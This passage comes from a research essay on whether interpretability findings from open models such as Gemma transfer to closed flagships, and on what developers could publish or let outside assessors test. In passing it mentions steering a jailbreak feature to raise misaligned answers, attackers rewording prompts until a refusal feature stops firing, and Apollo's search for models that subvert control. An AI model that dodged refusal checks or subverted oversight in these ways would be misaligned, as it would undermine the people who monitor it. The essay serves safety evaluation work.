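These neuron studies used open models, so they do not show that the method works on a closed flagship. The closest link to a closed model is a set of features that Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. These features track how far along a line of text the model is and help determine where it breaks the line. Shabalin and Piotrowski found eight clear features of this kind at one layer of Gemma 3 4B, and seven of them closely follow a single neuron.

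| Method | Open models | Closed models | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Gemma, Qwen, Llama | Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4o | Persona features that cause misalignment |
| Linear probes | Gemma 2 9B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Detecting harmful requests, with different data |
| NLAs | Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview | The same training method |
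| Neurons | Gemma, Qwen, Llama, Kimi K3 | None in these studies | Line-position features from Claude, found in Gemma's neurons |

### Finding what nobody thought to look for

Defenders of dictionaries reply that a probe can detect only what someone has already thought of and labeled, while a dictionary learns its features without being told what to find. Smith and colleagues accept this as a reason to expect dictionaries to help with safety, and their question-mark feature is a small example. Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly recommend starting with a probe when the target is known, and consider a dictionary more compelling when researchers want one set of features to reuse across many questions.

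The best example from a closed model is OpenAI's toxic persona feature. The search ranked every feature in the dictionary by how much it had changed, so nobody had to guess in advance that a villainous character was involved. But the researchers already knew which behaviour they wanted to explain. A dictionary would be more impressive if it revealed a problem that no one had noticed in the model's output.

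This reply is also weaker against the newer rivals, because NLAs and neurons don't need labeled examples of a target concept either. Using an NLA, Anthropic found faulty training data that nobody had been looking for. Dictionaries do have practical advantages over NLAs. A feature has a numerical value on every token, so researchers can count how often it fires over millions of documents. An NLA would have to generate a paragraph for each token, which would be far slower, and the paragraphs could include invented details.

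The argument is also limited for outsiders interested in a flagship, because they cannot use a dictionary for Gemma to find an unexpected feature that only Gemini has.

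## What could a developer publish to make transfer testable?

If Google released a dictionary trained on Gemini, outsiders could not run it without Gemini's activations. The file would still give a clue to the model's size, because each feature's direction would have as many dimensions as Gemini's activations. If the release included transcoders for several layers, outsiders could also multiply one feature's direction by another's encoder row to see which features feed which. But they could not tell what the features mean, because they would have no texts on which the features fire.

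To make transfer testable, a developer would have to publish measurements or examples from the flagship, or let outsiders take the measurements themselves.

### Why developers hold back

Anthropic withheld details of Claude 3 Sonnet from its paper on that model's features, citing safety and competition. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, lets OpenAI request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

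Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI a score of zero on disclosure of its largest public data sources. A developer that keeps those sources secret is unlikely to publish feature examples taken from its training text, though it could use public text instead.

Two other risks seem likely, even if developers rarely state them. An attacker who can see how strongly a refusal feature fires on a prompt could reword the prompt until it stops firing. A competitor could train its own model to reproduce the flagship's feature strengths, which may contain more information than its replies. These risks are good reasons to withhold detailed readings from the flagship, but much weaker reasons to withhold a single percentage.

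### One recipe for many sizes

A developer could train dictionaries in the same way on models of several sizes and measure how agreement between them changes with the size gap. Google has already trained such dictionaries for its open models in Gemma Scope 2, which covers a hundredfold range of sizes. McDougall and colleagues used the same widths and L0 targets throughout, and trained their most detailed dictionaries at matching depths, about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through each model. They did not measure how many features recur from one size to the next, but anyone can do so with the published files.

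A dictionary of a given width has fewer features per residual stream dimension in a larger model. With 262,144 features, the dictionary for Gemma 3 1B has 228 per dimension, while the one for Gemma 3 27B has only 49, so a drop in agreement might only mean that the larger model's dictionary was too small. A fairer test would compare the 65,536-feature dictionary for the 1B model, which has 57 features per dimension, with the 262,144-feature dictionary for the 27B model.

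This option reveals nothing about the flagship, but it requires a long extrapolation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 65% of the 1B model's features recur in the 27B model, and that the share falls by 8 percentage points each time the larger model triples in size. A flagship with 2.7 trillion parameters would be a hundred times as large as the 27B model, or about 4.2 triplings. On that trend, about 31% of the features would recur in the flagship. If the true decline were 6 points per tripling, the share would be about 40%. The flagship may also differ in architecture and training, which a trend across Gemma 3 models cannot capture.

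The developer could show whether the trend holds in the flagship by publishing one measurement, the share of features that recur, while keeping the flagship's dictionary private.

### Statistics measured inside the company

The most direct statistic a developer could publish is the agreement between the sibling's dictionary and the flagship's. Readers would also need, for each model, the agreement between dictionaries trained from different seeds. Ognev and colleagues made part of this comparison for small open models, but no developer appears to have published such a comparison for a flagship.

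Most of the work would be training a second dictionary on the flagship, if the company has only one. The company could match a random sample of 10,000 features rather than all of them and still estimate the share with a counterpart to within about one percentage point.

The developer should measure what share of the open model's features have a match in the closed model, and the reverse. It should report common and rare features separately, because a high overall match rate could hide the fact that most rare features are missing.

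A stitch, the linear map between two models' activations, would take fewer resources if the sibling already has a dictionary. The stitch that Chen and colleagues trained between Gemma 2 2B and 9B has only about 16.5 million weights. For a model with activation vectors as long as Gemma 3 27B's, one layer's activations over the same number of training tokens would take up about 250 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, which fits on one drive.

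The company could transfer the sibling's dictionary to the flagship and publish how much variance it explains there, alongside the same figure for a dictionary of equal width and L0 trained on the flagship itself. But an average would hide failures on particular concepts, such as the Greek steering vector that did not transfer through Chen and colleagues' stitch. Publishing results for each feature would be more useful and would still not reveal the map.

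Linear stitches may also understate what two models share. In all twelve pairings that Ognev and colleagues tested, one model's features from a shared dictionary reconstructed the other's activations better than the best stitch did. A developer could connect its flagship to a public dictionary of this kind through a new encoder and decoder, and keep both private. Each feature has the same number in every model, so the developer could publish how closely the activations of feature 8319, for example, match between the flagship and the open models on the same text. A network with random weights would serve as the control.

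Neither method would reveal what is unique to the flagship. The developer could estimate how much is missing by comparing the attached dictionary with one trained only on the flagship. If the attached dictionary explained 70% of the variance and the flagship-only dictionary explained 80%, the shared features would miss at least 10 percentage points. However, a rare feature for a dangerous behaviour might account for a tiny fraction of one point, so even a small gap would not rule one out.

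Outsiders would have to trust all these figures. A company could try several layers and text collections and publish the most flattering result. It could reduce this problem by announcing its method in advance and releasing code that anyone can run on a pair of open models.

### Feature strengths on public text

Anthropic has published descriptions and examples of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI has done the same for GPT-4, both without releasing the dictionary. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did something similar with a different tool. Their readers can click on a word in selected transcripts and read an English explanation of Claude's activation there, but the tool remains private.

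Outsiders can run the published examples through an open model and look for a feature that fires on them. But a feature's strongest examples represent it poorly. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that most of the time the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature activates, the text is unrelated to the bridge. Two features could therefore match on their top examples but differ on most of the text where they fire.

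A better release would give the strength of every active feature on every token of a fixed public text collection. Outsiders could run the same text through Gemma and pair the features themselves, using any matching rule they liked. For 10 million tokens, the file would be a manageable 18 gigabytes, assuming 300 active features per token and six bytes to store each feature's index and strength. A feature that fires on one token in a million would have only about ten examples, so researchers would need extra text on the rare subjects that interest them.

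This option would let outsiders do much more of the work, but it exposes more to attackers and competitors than summary statistics do. The company could leave out features related to refusals or weapons, but those are the features safety researchers would most want to compare. Outsiders also could not use the data to measure a feature's effect on output, because that requires intervening in the flagship.

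Structured access, which lets outsiders use a model's internals under controls without receiving the weights, is a possible compromise. Approved researchers could submit their own text and receive feature strengths, or request a steering experiment, while the company logged and limited their queries. Neuronpedia provides a similar service for open models, but for a closed flagship this is still a proposal.

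### Predictions that outsiders register

Outsiders could also study the sibling, publish a prediction about the flagship, and have the developer test it. The developer would reveal only the result. Each test would take staff time, and tests of particular features would also require a dictionary for the flagship.

Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, describes how Goodfire used Ai2's fully open post-training pipeline to predict changes in an open model's behaviour before a full training run. The prediction was about the effects of training rather than about another model, but it shows that interpretability researchers can commit to a prediction before seeing the result.

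Anthropic's rhyme experiments show why the success criterion should also be set before the test. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the line-break test on Claude Opus 4.6, steering worked about half the time. Without a threshold set in advance, it is unclear whether that counts as a successful replication.

Suppose Google agreed to test two predictions from Gemma 3 27B on Gemini. The first concerns the jailbreak feature that Vetter and colleagues found. The second concerns the two-step circuit for questions like the one about Dallas. The feature test would have four steps:

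1. The researcher publishes 2,000 prompts with the Gemma feature's peak strength on each. They include jailbreaks, ordinary requests and harmless roleplay. The roleplay matters because a general roleplay feature would also fire on many jailbreaks.
2. Google runs the prompts through Gemini and uses half of them to find the Gemini feature with the highest correlation.
3. Google measures that feature's correlation on the other half, in case the match on the first half was partly luck.
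4. Google turns the feature up, changing Gemini's activations by the same relative amount as in the Gemma experiment. It does the same with 50 random features.

For the circuit, the researcher supplies 100 questions that both models answer correctly. Google replaces the features for one state, such as Texas, with those for another, such as California, and counts how often the answer changes to the new state's capital. It then restores the original state's features and replaces the features for the answer at the same layers, such as swapping Austin for Sacramento. Claude and Qwen differed in the champagne test on which kind of replacement worked better, so either could work better here.

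The researcher would register thresholds like these in advance. All the numbers are invented except the 62%, which Vetter and colleagues measured:

| Measurement | In Gemma 3 27B | Result for transfer | Result against transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation on the second half of the prompts | 0.80 between two seeds | At least 0.60 | Below 0.30 |
| Misaligned answers with the feature turned up | 62% | At least 20%, and ten times the average for random features | No more than with random features |
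| Answers that follow the new state | 70 of 100 | At least 50, and more than when replacing the answer | Under 20, with at least 50 when replacing the answer |

Any result in between would be inconclusive. If neither replacement changed Gemini's answers, the intervention may have been too weak. If the correlation were low, Google should repeat the search in a second Gemini dictionary with a different seed.

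If the feature passed the correlation test but failed the steering test, the Gemma finding might still help with monitoring Gemini, but not with changing its behaviour.

Even if both predictions were correct, Gemma's dictionaries might not have helped. Most capable language models probably represent jailbreaks and know which state Dallas is in, so someone without the dictionaries might have made the same predictions. A larger trial should therefore include one group of forecasters who can only chat with Gemma and another who use dictionaries for an unrelated open model such as Qwen. Comparing forecasters who use Gemma's dictionaries with the first group would test whether the dictionaries make Gemma a better guide, and comparing them with the second would test whether Gemma's relation to Gemini helps.

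The trial would need many predictions. If each group made 100 different predictions, a gap between scores of 70 and 50 would be very unlikely to arise by chance, whereas a gap between 14 and 10 out of 20 easily could. The organisers should draw features at random from those that reappear when the seed changes, because a company that chose the features could pick ones it already knew would match. Google should also commit to publishing every result.

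Developers already accept a related kind of outside test. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm safety claims or provide more evidence about them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around verifying or falsifying developers' safety claims. Registered predictions would use the same approach, except that outsiders would make the claims.

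### Outside researchers inside the company

Outside evaluators have usually worked through an interface that returns text. When METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the model's unedited reasoning and a version without some safeguards, but the list of what it provided does not include activations. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post.

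Researchers who work inside a company could do more, because someone with a model checkpoint and the right permissions can record activations and train a dictionary on them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 16, 2026) announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Depending on the assessment, the resources available include model checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data, according to OpenAI's description as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

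Goodfire is the obvious candidate to test transfer. It will use its own software to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, and it has already trained dictionaries for large open models. It could compare a released flagship with gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model that has public dictionaries. But the announced purpose of the work is to monitor and debug training runs and improve alignment, and the stated aims of the four pilots don't include a comparison with an open model.

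Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers, though it also plans to publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Other ties also complicate Goodfire's independence. Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, backs the company, and The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI considered buying it. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the report, Goodfire declined.

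The other pilots have more detailed public terms. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests and takes no payment. OpenAI must approve Transluce's embedded staff and any extra access, but Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused. The agreement also provides for the safety committee of OpenAI's foundation to receive the unredacted findings.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models subvert attempts to control them. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

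Critics say this falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objects that assessors cannot read the company's internal messages and that few can speak freely with staff. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. For a transfer test, reading internal messages matters less than having access to activations and the right to publish a few numbers.

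Those numbers could still be hard to use if OpenAI redacted the layer, the dictionary's width and the number of active features as intellectual property. Readers would see a match rate of 40%, for example, without knowing what rate to expect. An assessor could avoid most of this problem by agreeing in advance to also publish the match rate between dictionaries that differ only in their random seed.

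Transluce's agreement also bars it from publishing results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. A comparison between gpt-oss-20b and a released flagship would not break that rule. But Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise during internal use, often long before release. Under terms like Transluce's, the public would not learn whether findings from an open model hold in unreleased models.
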